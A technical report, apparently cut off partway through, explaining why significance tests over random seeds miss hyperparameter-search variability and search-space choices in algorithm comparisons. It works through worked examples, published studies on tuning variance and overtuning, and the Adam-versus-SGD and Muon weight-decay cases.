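# Why significance tests do not protect algorithm comparisons from hyperparameter choices

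## How two learning algorithms are compared

Much machine learning research compares algorithms. A researcher proposes a new learning algorithm (a procedure that turns data into a model), runs it and an older algorithm on a standard task, and reports which one scored higher. Most training involves chance, so both scores would change slightly if the researcher ran everything again. Careful researchers therefore train each algorithm several times and apply a significance test to the difference in scores. They treat a small p-value as grounds for claiming that one algorithm outperforms the other.

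The scores also depend on hyperparameters, which are values people choose before training starts, such as the size of the step the algorithm takes at each update. The usual significance test compares the algorithms only at the values the experimenter picked, so its p-value does not indicate whether the same algorithm would still perform better at other reasonable values.

### Training and tuning

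*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, training, an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent goes through the training data in small batches and adjusts the model's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) after each batch to reduce the error. In the outer loop, tuning or hyperparameter optimization, the researcher runs the whole inner loop for each of several hyperparameter settings and keeps the setting whose trained model scores best. A setting here specifies a value for every hyperparameter of the algorithm.

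In *Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) describe parameters as an output of the learner and hyperparameters as an input. They write the learner as a function that takes a data set D and a hyperparameter setting λ and returns a model. Training fixes λ and fits a model. Tuning searches for the λ with the lowest c(λ), the estimated error on new data. The search space lists the hyperparameters to tune and the range of values allowed for each. Because c has no formula and no gradient to guide the search, the only way to learn c(λ) is to train a model with λ and measure its error. Tuning therefore takes a lot of compute, and everyone has to stop after a limited number of settings. That number, or the compute used to try them, is the tuning budget.

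A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training data in the inner loop, and compare settings in the outer loop on validation data held out from training. Validation scores are noisy, and choosing the best of many favors settings that happened to suit those particular validation examples. The winner's validation score therefore overstates how well it will do on new data, so researchers report a score on the test data, which neither loop has used. When data is scarce, they often replace the single division with cross-validation, in which they cut the data into, say, five parts, train five times with a different part left out for scoring each time, and average the five scores.

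Grid search and random search are two simple ways to run the outer loop. In grid search, the experimenter lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains at every combination. In random search, the experimenter specifies a distribution for each hyperparameter and draws settings from it. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random trials find good settings more efficiently than a grid does. Bischl and colleagues explain why with an example in which only one of two hyperparameters affects the score. A three-by-three grid takes nine training runs but tries only three different values of that hyperparameter, whereas nine random draws try nine.

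For a search over five hyperparameters, with cross-validation used both to choose the setting and to make the final estimate, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) counts 51,210 training runs for the full grid and 5,010 for random search with 100 settings. It also notes that the random search may miss narrow regions where the algorithm does well. One more elaborate method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next setting.

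All of these methods leave decisions to the experimenter. Grid search needs a spacing between values, random search needs distributions to draw from, and both need a search space and a budget. Cooper and colleagues call the spacing and the distributions hyper-hyperparameters. A plainer name for all of these decisions is "search choices". Cooper and colleagues note that experimenters often set the grid by hand to values recommended in well-known older papers, and often don't give their reasons in the papers they write.

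### Seeds, and the test over them

Computers generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, called the seed, so the sequence changes only when the seed does. In a typical training run, the seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a language model, uses its seed to set the starting values of one group of trainable weights and to shuffle the data. The text corpus, hyperparameters and number of training steps stay the same from run to run, so any spread in the scores comes from training itself.

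That spread differs from the uncertainty due to the limited size of the test set, which papers often report. According to teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, an error bar for test-set uncertainty does not show how the method would do if someone ran training again. Finding that out requires repeated training runs.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, changing the random seed alone can make one algorithm look like two different ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with the same hyperparameters but a different seed each time, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups differed significantly in a two-sample test averaged over the course of training (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Using several seeds is now conventional,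 but *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that many recent papers report only the average over them, not the variance.

The standard test works as follows. Train algorithm A with n_A seeds and algorithm B with n_B seeds, and compute each algorithm's mean score and standard deviation s. The null hypothesis is that the two long-run mean scores are equal. The test statistic, in the version known as Welch's t-test, is

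t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

The denominator of t is the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the experiment. So t is the observed difference measured in standard errors. Researchers compare t with a reference distribution, whose shape depends on the number of runs, to get the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

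The American Statistical Association defines a p-value as a probability "under a specified statistical model" and notes that it does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). A small p-value can also be a false alarm. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms with five seeds each and got p = 0.031, although the two performed equally well. With a threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in twenty between equally good algorithms will produce a false alarm, even when all the assumptions hold.

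A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the true difference that the test would not reject at the 5% level, so it excludes zero exactly when the difference is significant. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, provided the statistical model was valid. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes this series of intervals, not any single one. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents still overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

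Both definitions depend on what counts as a repetition. Usually it means training both algorithms again from new seeds, with the same code, data and hyperparameters. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, treat runs that differ only in the seed as replicates of one training procedure. They add that when all runs share a test set, as they usually do, the result concerns the difference on that test set.

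Other experimenters let the seed control more. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a new seed also redraws the data and how they are split, so error bars "over seeds" cover more sources of variation. Because coverage differs in this way, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, requires a checklist with every submission, with guidelines for authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture. A separate item covers how the authors chose their hyperparameters. An author can answer both items fully and still report error bars that leave out the choice of hyperparameters.

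A test or interval computed over repeated runs at fixed hyperparameters will go by the name "seed-only test" from here on.

### Five learning rates, five significant results

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Algorithms A and B each have one hyperparameter worth tuning, the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. An experimenter trains both at five learning rates, using five seeds for each algorithm at each rate. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on a test set, averaged over the five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points in every case.

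| Learning rate (invented data) | A | B | A − B | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70 | 79 | −9 | −28.5 |
| Low | 80 | 81 | −1 | −3.2 |
| Middle | 84 | 82 | +2 | 6.3 |
| High | 80 | 81 | −1 | −3.2 |
| Highest | 60 | 79 | −19 | −60.1 |

The standard error of each difference is √(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5), or about 0.32 points. At the middle learning rate, A leads by 2 points, or 6.3 standard errors, so t is 6.3. With five runs per algorithm and equal standard deviations, Welch's formula gives 8 degrees of freedom (the number that sets the shape of the reference distribution), and a t above about 2.3 or below about −2.3 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value at the middle rate is about 0.0002, and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead is roughly 1.3 to 2.7 points. By the usual standards, a paper that used the middle rate could report that A significantly outperforms B.

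A paper that used any of the other four rates could report, with equal justification, that B is better. At the low and high rates, B leads by 1 point, with t about −3.2 and p about 0.013. At the two extreme rates, B leads by 9 and 19 points, with very small p-values. All five results are significant, one in favor of A and four in favor of B.

A stricter significance threshold does not remove the conflict. The Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution when running several tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so p must be below 0.01 here. B's two 1-point leads narrowly miss this threshold, but A's lead at the middle rate and B's leads at the extremes pass easily. None of the five results has to be a false alarm like the one Colas and colleagues constructed. If the means in the table are close to the long-run means, each result is correct for its own learning rate, and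 the contradiction appears only when "A beats B at this rate" is shortened to "A beats B".

Tuning both algorithms helps, but the outcome then depends on the search choices. Suppose the validation scores follow the same pattern as the test scores. A grid search over all five rates picks the middle one for both algorithms and puts A ahead, 84 to 82. If the grid omits the middle rate, A's best score is 80 and B's is 81, so B comes out ahead, again significantly.

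The numbers are invented, but their basic imbalance is realistic. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset they examined. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

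A reader who saw only the middle row of the table could not know about the other four. The rest of this report addresses what a researcher has to run and report, beyond a significant difference over seeds, before fairly concluding that A is better than B.

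## What a test over random seeds measures, and what it leaves out

A seed-only test compares algorithm A at one setting with algorithm B at one setting, so its result is conditional on those two settings. The p-value and confidence interval account for how the scores might have differed with other seeds, but not for how they might have differed if the experimenter had ended up with other settings.

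A few papers state this limitation explicitly. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), which studies an alternative to the standard way of training neural networks, reports 95% intervals computed from seed-by-seed differences between methods and warns that they "do not describe dataset uncertainty or hyperparameter-selection uncertainty".

How much the missing uncertainty matters depends on how the settings were chosen. Usually each came from a single search, which could have selected a different value. The search covered only the values someone chose to include, and it selected among them by comparing noisy scores.

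### One search is one draw

Experimenters commonly tune each algorithm once and then train it at the selected setting with k new seeds. The tuning also involves chance, because random search samples settings at random and even grid search can select a different setting when the seeds or the validation split change. Repeating the search might select a setting that works a little better or a little worse for the algorithm.

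A simple model shows what this does to the test. Write the score of A's i-th run as

score = M_A + h_A + e_i.

M_A is A's expected tuned performance, meaning its average score over many repeats of the whole procedure, including the search. The term h_A is how far the setting found by this particular search lies, by chance, above or below M_A, and it has variance u² across searches. The term e_i is seed noise, with variance s². All k runs share one setting, so h_A is the same in every run. B's scores have the same structure.

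Now suppose that the two algorithms are equally good, so that M_A = M_B. The difference between their mean scores is then

(h_A − h_B) + (A's average seed noise − B's average seed noise).

The first bracket is the tuning gap, the part of a measured difference that exists because one algorithm's setting suits it better than the other's. It has variance 2u². The seed noise has variance 2s²/k. The experimenter, however, estimates the standard error from the spread among runs at a fixed setting, and that spread contains only seed noise. So the test divides the difference by √(2s²/k), and the resulting statistic has variance

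(2u² + 2s²/k) / (2s²/k) = 1 + k·u²/s².

A z-test, which is a t-test with s known exactly, assumes that this variance is 1 and counts a result as significant when the statistic lies beyond ±1.96. The actual false-positive rate is the probability that a standard normal variable is farther from zero than 1.96/√(1 + k·u²/s²). The table gives this rate for a test with a nominal rate of 5%.

| Seeds per algorithm (k) | u = s/2 | u = s | u = 2s |
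|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| 5 | 19% | 42% | 67% |
| 10 | 29% | 55% | 76% |
| 50 | 59% | 78% | 89% |

Running more seeds raises the error rate, because it shrinks the standard error in the test statistic's denominator without changing the tuning gap. With unlimited seeds, the test would measure the tuning gap exactly. Two hyperparameter searches almost never find equally good settings, so the test would almost always find a significant difference.

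Half of these errors favor the new algorithm, so with five seeds and u = s, a researcher whose new algorithm is no better than the old one has about a 21% chance of finding it significantly better. A t-test with 8 degrees of freedom, which accounts for estimating s from so few runs, lowers the total error rate only from 42% to about 37%. If one algorithm is harder to tune than the other, the average of their search variances replaces u², so high variance in either search can raise the error rate.

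A "false positive" here is a result that wrongly indicates that one algorithm is better after tuning. The same result may still be correct about the two settings compared, and with 50 seeds it very likely is.

### How much searches vary

Everything in the table depends on the ratio of u to s, which has to be measured. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured u and s in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* on five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. To measure the variation from training, they fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Redrawing the data changed the scores most. The initial weights generally contributed less than half as much variance as the data did, and about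 as much as the order of the training examples did.

To measure the variance from tuning, they held all the training randomness fixed and ran 20 independent searches with each of three tuning methods (random search, grid search and Bayesian optimization), each search trying up to 200 settings. On average, the searches produced about as much variance as the initial weights did. So when the seed controls only the initialization, u is roughly equal to s, as in the middle column of the table. When the seed also redraws the data, s is larger and the left-hand column is probably more accurate. But 200 settings is a lot to try. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the variance depends on the number of settings tried, and a search that stops after ten will probably be less consistent.

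With little or no tuning, the ratio can be much higher. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) drew settings at random for three algorithms that learn from a handful of examples, trained 9,000 models, and fitted a statistical model that separates the sources of variation. The variance was 0.0018 between settings and 0.00003 between seeds. Runs with the same seed and setting also differed somewhat. If this leftover variance counts as run-to-run noise, the variance between settings was still about four times as large as the noise variance, which corresponds to u = 2s. Because these settings were arbitrary rather than the winners of searches, their spread reflects the choices of a researcher who takes the first plausible values, and it overstates u for someone who tunes properly.

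Omi and colleagues found that hyperparameters and seeds mattered about equally in their best quarter of settings, which agrees with the lower figure from Bouthillier and colleagues. Together, the three studies suggest that a decent search reduces u to about the size of s, and that u is seldom negligible. Omi and colleagues conclude that adding seeds cannot make up for a search that explored too little.

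### Why a hundred runs can be worth two

Bouthillier and colleagues also describe the problem as one of correlation. Runs that share a search are not independent, because a lucky setting lifts all of them together. If a single score has variance v and the average correlation between two runs is ρ, the mean of k runs has variance

v/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρ·v.

In the notation of the model above, v = s² + u² and ρ = u²/(s² + u²), and the formula reduces to s²/k + u². As k grows, the first term approaches zero but u² remains, so however many runs the experimenter adds, their mean is never more precise than the mean of 1/ρ independent runs, each with its own search. When u = s, ρ is one half, and the limit is two independent runs.

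For each of five tasks, they compared up to 100 runs that followed a single hyperparameter search with runs that each had their own search. When only the initial weights varied, which they describe as the predominant practice, adding runs helped very little. In the best case, a language task called RTE, the precision leveled off at that of two fully independent runs. The shared tuning was only part of the cause, because these runs also shared a data split and a data order. Redrawing the data for every run raised the limit to the equivalent of between two and ten independent runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the tuning raised it to between two and 100.

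That last range best isolates the effect of sharing a single search, because the search is all that the runs still had in common. On one task, even an unlimited number of runs sharing a search would be worth only two independent runs. On another, sharing a search did no visible harm up to 100 runs. Under the model, the false-positive rate with five seeds would range from 42% on the first task to about 6% on the second. Readers of a published comparison usually can't tell where in that range it falls, because someone would have to repeat the search to find out.

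The same arithmetic applies to any random stage that all the runs share. Knopov and Shvai analyzed 125 runs of the language model BERT, in which 25 versions were pretrained from different seeds and each was fine-tuned five times (fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training for a particular task). Runs that started from the same pretrained version had a correlation of 0.38 on two tasks and 0.13, barely distinguishable from zero, on a third. By the 1/ρ rule, unlimited fine-tuning runs from one pretrained version give about as much information as 2.6 full repetitions on the first two tasks and about eight on the third. Knopov and Shvai conclude that a run has to include every random stage that the compared methods would repeat, and that omitting one means estimating a narrower quantity. Tuning is such a stage, and including it means repeating the search as well as the training.

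### The search space is a decision

Repeating the search would account for u, because u describes different outcomes of the same search, but not for the choice of search space. M_A is A's average performance when someone tunes it over a particular search space with a particular budget. A different space gives a different M_A, and the same is true of M_B and of the difference between them. A thousand repetitions would estimate M_A − M_B very precisely, but only for one search space. Someone who picked other ranges would be estimating a different number, possibly with the opposite sign, as happened in the invented example when the grid left out the middle learning rate.

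Averaging reduces noise when the noisy quantity is drawn from a distribution and can be drawn again. This works for random seeds and for the settings that a random search tries. The search space, however, is chosen by the researcher, based on earlier papers, what worked last time and how much computing time is available. It wasn't drawn from a population of search spaces, so no standard error can measure how different it might have been.

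One can try to treat the choice of search space as a random draw. Bouthillier and colleagues had to do this for grid search, which has no randomness of its own. They call the choice of range arbitrary, since a grid might increase in powers of 2 or 10, or in steps of 0.25 or 0.5. For each repetition, they shifted the ranges slightly at random. These shifts account for experimenters who would have used nearly the same grid, but not for one who would have searched learning rates a hundred times lower or tuned a hyperparameter that the others left at its default.

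In 2020, Jordan and colleagues proposed evaluating each reinforcement learning algorithm at hyperparameters drawn at random from a distribution that the experimenter specifies. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone still has to choose a sensible distribution. The average results have a clear meaning only relative to that distribution, so two researchers who choose different distributions can still disagree, however many runs they do.

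The choice of search space is a worse problem for a seed-only test than the luck of a single search, because it can systematically favor one algorithm, for instance when the ranges come from experience with that algorithm. Errors from search luck are random, and over many papers they would favor new and old algorithms equally often. When the search space favors one side, adding seeds only increases confidence in a biased result.

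### Winners picked on noisy scores

Hyperparameter searches often compare settings by their validation scores from a single training run each. Suppose all K settings were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise with standard deviation τ. The highest score would still exceed the true value by up to about τ√(2 ln K), or 2.7 standard deviations for 40 settings.

The real inflation can be much smaller than the formula predicts. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured it for a program that searches over models automatically. The formula predicted up to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, but the measured inflation reached only 0.27 points. All the candidates were scored on the same held-out examples, so an easy batch raised every score together and gave none of them an advantage.

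Selecting on noisy scores causes two problems. The first is that the winner's score is too high. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of programs that learn to play Atari games, traces this to the statistical problem of picking the best of many noisy candidates, and warns that it can lead to wrong conclusions about which model is better. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) took the best settings from its searches and ran them on five seeds that the searches had not used. Performance often dropped, and on one small control task, the best settings from one search method did more than four times worse. A paper therefore gives its own method an unfair advantage if it reports scores on tuning seeds for that method and on new seeds for its competitors.

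Tuning may also select a setting that is not the algorithm's best. Fresh seeds will then give an unbiased score for that setting, but the score will understate what the algorithm can do, so the ranking of the algorithms can change.

Patterson and colleagues ran four reinforcement learning algorithms on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft, with 250 runs of each algorithm on each task at every setting in a large grid. With that many runs, they could be confident of each algorithm's best setting and of the correct order of the four. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing much smaller samples from the stored runs, as if each paper's researchers had done only a few runs per setting, and counted how often the algorithms came out in the wrong order.

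| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Part of the reason is that scores in reinforcement learning don't cluster around an average. In 250 runs of one algorithm on the pole-balancing task, all with the same default setting, about 70% ended near a score of 20 and about 30% near 250. By simple probability, the average of three such runs will be near 20 about a third of the time and above 170 about a fifth of the time. Comparing dozens of settings on averages like these is close to a lottery. (The pole-balancing task was still the easiest one on which to rank the algorithms, presumably because they were far apart.)

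More runs helped here but did harm in the earlier calculation because they were used differently. Patterson and colleagues gave the extra runs to every setting in the grid, which makes the choice of setting more reliable and so reduces u. The usual practice is to tune with few runs and add seeds afterwards for the final comparison, which shrinks the standard error but leaves u unchanged.

An ordering counts as wrong if any two of the four algorithms swap places, even two that are nearly tied, so the error rate would be lower for a comparison of just two algorithms. The simulation also does not apply a significance test, which would have stopped some of the wrong orderings from becoming claims. The correct order is correct only for this grid, which had 48 settings for each of two algorithms and 72 for each of the other two. The zeros in the last row therefore show only that 100 runs per setting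 recover the correct order for this search space.

### When more tuning makes things worse

Outside reinforcement learning, scores are less erratic, but a hyperparameter search can still replace a good setting with a worse one. At each point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. A new leader may have a higher error on new data than the setting it replaced. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the test error of the current leader minus the lowest test error of any setting that has led so far.

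To compare searches, relative overtuning is used, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement in test error that the search had achieved over its first or default setting. A value of 0.1 means that the search has lost a tenth of its best improvement. At 1 it has lost all of it, and above 1 the experimenter would have done better to keep the first setting.

Schneider and colleagues computed overtuning for the stored search histories of seven earlier projects. It was zero in about 60% of searches, below 0.1 in about 70%, and above 1, which they call severe, in about 10%. These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning barely improved test performance at any point, because the ratio is meaningless there. The projects differed a lot. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

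Overtuning was more common for some algorithms than others, which can bias a comparison between them; an equal amount on both sides would do little harm. In a more detailed analysis of 14,400 searches on ten classification problems, the odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for Elastic Net, a simple linear method. Overtuning was also more likely with small data sets and weak validation. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds by nearly half, and replacing a single validation split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut them by more than a third. So a flexible algorithm tuned on a small data set against one validation split may enter the final comparison with a worse setting than it had earlier in the search, and a seed-only test would measure the performance of that worse setting very accurately.

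### When everyone tunes on the test set

Tuning on the test data, which textbooks forbid, is the most direct way to pick winners using the wrong scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) examines how much harm this does, and its answer weighs seriously against the findings above.

The researchers used five benchmarks, two with images or image-like signals and three with language, and eight neural networks on each. For each network, they split the data 30 times. For each split, they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, trained a model with each, and recorded its accuracy on the validation and test data. They trained 36,000 models in total. From each batch of 30, they picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy. The difference between the two models' test accuracies is how much an experimenter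 gains by cheating and choosing settings by test accuracy.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned networks on the test data instead of validation data, the gain was real but mostly small. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and from about 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, where the test sets are small. In 35 of 40 cases, it was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions. More important for comparisons, all the networks gained similar amounts. When every network was tuned on the test data, a network overtook a competitor in the average ranking in only 2 of the 40 cases, both near-ties, and the top network stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When only one network was tuned on the test data and its competitors were tuned on validation data, that network moved up in 18 of the 40 cases.

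So the optimism from picking a winner largely cancels when both sides benefit from it equally. This does not contradict Patterson and colleagues, whose scores were far noisier and whose simulated papers had only a few runs. Fregonara and colleagues ranked the networks by their averages over 30 complete repetitions, each with its own search, which averaged out the luck of any one search. They also tried only random search with 30 settings, and mention that methods that learn from earlier scores might exploit the test data more.

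An ordinary paper reports only one repetition, and the data from Fregonara and colleagues also shows how much a single repetition can mislead. They compared eight networks, which form 28 pairs. Between two repetitions that both used proper validation tuning, the order differed on average for 2.5 pairs (9%) on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 pairs (26%) on a paraphrase-detection task. New data splits and new initial weights caused some of these differences, so they don't measure tuning luck alone.

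Zhang and Zhao give an example of unequal treatment distorting a comparison. They compared Orcetra, a small program they had written to choose a model and its hyperparameters automatically, with two established programs on 513 data sets. Orcetra beat one of them, FLAML, on 393 data sets and lost on 91 (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶). They then found that Orcetra had been scoring every candidate on the test data and reporting the best, while its competitors used the test data once. Orcetra had also overrun its 60-second limit, taking a median of 120 seconds. After they moved the selection to validation data, enforced the time limit and gave all three programs equal computing power, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 data sets and lost on 62 (p = 0.39).

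The second comparison covered only 143 data sets and so had less power to detect a difference, but Orcetra's share of wins on those same data sets also fell, from 59% to 34%. Zhang and Zhao scored one set of searches both ways and attributed 4.8 points of the drop to selection on the test data. Most of the rest came from the unequal computing time. This test was over data sets, not seeds, but in either case an extremely small p-value rules out chance as the explanation without showing whether the two sides had the same opportunity to tune.

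### Why a stricter threshold does not help

A correction for multiple comparisons does not normally solve these problems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. Both adjust for the number of p-values the experimenter has computed, which is normally taken to be the number of tests in the paper. If the paper has only one comparison of A and B, the correction changes nothing.

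Suppose the paper has ten comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. In the model from the beginning of this section, with five seeds and u = s, a comparison between equally good algorithms is still significant about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 0.5%. With 50 seeds, it is significant about 69% of the time. Lowering the threshold does not correct the p-values, which are computed from a standard error that leaves out the variation between searches.

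Different search spaces, like the five learning rates, can produce opposite results that are both true, so there may be no false positive for the test to prevent. With enough seeds, both results will pass any significance threshold.

Picking the best of many settings from noisy scores is a multiple-comparisons problem, so a significance test could in principle correct for it. But those comparisons happen during the search, and papers rarely count them. In the grids that Patterson and colleagues used, one algorithm had 72 settings and another had 48, so a single reported comparison came from 3,456 possible pairings. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.000014. That would protect against a lucky winning score, although running the winner on fresh seeds gives the same protection with less computation. The correction would not help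 an algorithm whose search had settled on the wrong setting.

The guide itself describes the deeper problem, which statisticians call the garden of forking paths. When researchers make choices in response to their data, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number they report. The guide recommends committing to the analysis in advance and reporting every configuration, including unfavorable ones. For hyperparameters, a full count of tests would also have to include settings that nobody tried but another careful researcher might well have used. Such a setting has no p-value to correct until someone trains both algorithms with it, and the resulting scores are then more informative than any adjustment to the significance threshold.

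## Comparisons that changed when the hyperparameters were tuned

When researchers have repeated published comparisons of optimizers and fine-tuning methods with a wider hyperparameter search, the original difference has sometimes changed sign, sometimes shrunk but remained real, sometimes become too small to detect, and sometimes held up. How often each outcome occurs across the literature is unknown, because people usually rerun a comparison when they already suspect that the baseline was badly tuned. Published re-evaluations therefore probably contain more failures than rerunning a random sample of papers would produce.

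### Adam and SGD on CIFAR-10

The best-known dispute is about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight against its gradient with the same learning rate. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp also divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) argued that adaptive methods fit the training data well but produce models that do worse on new data than those trained with SGD.

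In one experiment, they trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 five times per optimizer, from different initial weights. SGD reached a test error of 7.65 ± 0.14%, and RMSProp, the best adaptive method, reached 9.60 ± 0.19%. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as in the paper's plots, the difference of 1.95 points is about 18 standard errors, and Welch's test gives a p-value below one in a million.

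Wilson and colleagues tuned each optimizer's learning rate and how that rate falls during training. They tried five or six learning rates per optimizer, with a policy of extending the grid whenever the best value lay at its edge. They left the other hyperparameters at their defaults because they considered a grid over all of them infeasible and thought these two mattered most. One of the hyperparameters left at its default was Adam's epsilon (ε), a small constant in the denominator of the update that prevents division by zero. Its usual default is 10⁻⁸.

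Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reran the experiment with the original code. With the original grid of learning rates, they again found higher test error for Adam and RMSProp. They then ran a random search that also covered epsilon for the adaptive methods and the momentum setting for SGD with momentum. For each optimizer, they tried 24 settings to find a good range and 16 more inside it, then ran the best setting five times. SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam all ended with nearly the same test error.

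Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison with grid search. SGD outperformed Adam when Adam kept its default epsilon, but the difference disappeared when the grid included larger epsilon values. The confidence intervals in their first comparison had looked decisive, and they use the example to motivate a more skeptical way of drawing conclusions from random search.

### Why a large epsilon makes Adam behave like SGD

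For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly at the start of training, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α·m / (√v + ε).

When ε is tiny, the denominator is roughly √v, which differs from weight to weight, so each weight gets its own step size. When ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is roughly ε for every weight, so the last line becomes w ← w − (α/ε)·m and the step size no longer adapts to each weight.

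SGD with momentum keeps a running sum of gradients, u ← γu + g, and updates the weight by w ← w − ηu. If β₁ = γ, then m = (1 − γ)u, and the two rules coincide when

α = ηε / (1 − γ).

Choi and colleagues prove a version of this result. It implies that a perfectly tuned Adam can never do worse than a perfectly tuned SGD with momentum, because Adam can approximate SGD with momentum arbitrarily closely when its hyperparameters are set suitably.

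Casual tuning would miss these settings because, under the formula, Adam's learning rate α has to grow in proportion to ε. In the final search on the VGG network, ε ranged from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ and α/ε from 0.1 to 10, so every learning rate was at least 100,000. The original grid of learning rates for Adam ran from 0.00005 to 0.005. With those learning rates and an ε of a million, the weights would barely move. Choi and colleagues avoided this by searching over ε and α/ε instead of ε and α.

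The gap reported in 2017 depended on the learning rate schedule as well as on Adam's epsilon. Using their own training code, Choi and colleagues kept the other optimizer hyperparameters at the 2017 values and searched only over the learning rate and its schedule. The optimizers again reached the same test error, within error bars. This result answers an objection that could be made to the rerun with ε = 10⁶, which is that Adam is barely adaptive at that setting, so the rerun shows only that Adam can imitate SGD. Choi and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They suggest treating Adam with the default epsilon and Adam with a tuned epsilon as two different optimizers, in which case the two papers don't contradict each other. But since the gap also closed without tuning epsilon, the 2017 result shows only that SGD did better on this network with that schedule and those defaults.

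On two other tasks, the ranking reversed. DeepOBS, a 2019 benchmark for optimizers, had tuned only the learning rate. When Choi and colleagues did the same, Adam did worse than SGD with momentum at classifying CIFAR-100 images, and slightly worse than plain SGD at predicting the text of *War and Peace*. After they tuned the schedule and all the optimizer hyperparameters, Adam came first, SGD with momentum second and plain SGD last on both tasks. These rankings also depend on search choices. Choi and colleagues chose most of the final search ranges after preliminary runs, and they acknowledge that their experience with particular models and optimizers influenced their first guesses.

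### Scaled weight decay for Muon

A newer case involves Muon, an optimizer that many developers of language models have adopted since 2025. Muon updates a whole weight matrix at a time and rescales each update to be about equally strong in every direction. Developers usually combine it with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The standard rule multiplies the weights by 1 − η_tλ before each update, where η_t is the learning rate at step t and λ is the decay coefficient.

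Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proposed multiplying the weights by 1 − η_t²λ/η_max instead, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run. The two rules agree when the learning rate is at its peak, but as it falls, the decay fades faster under the new rule.

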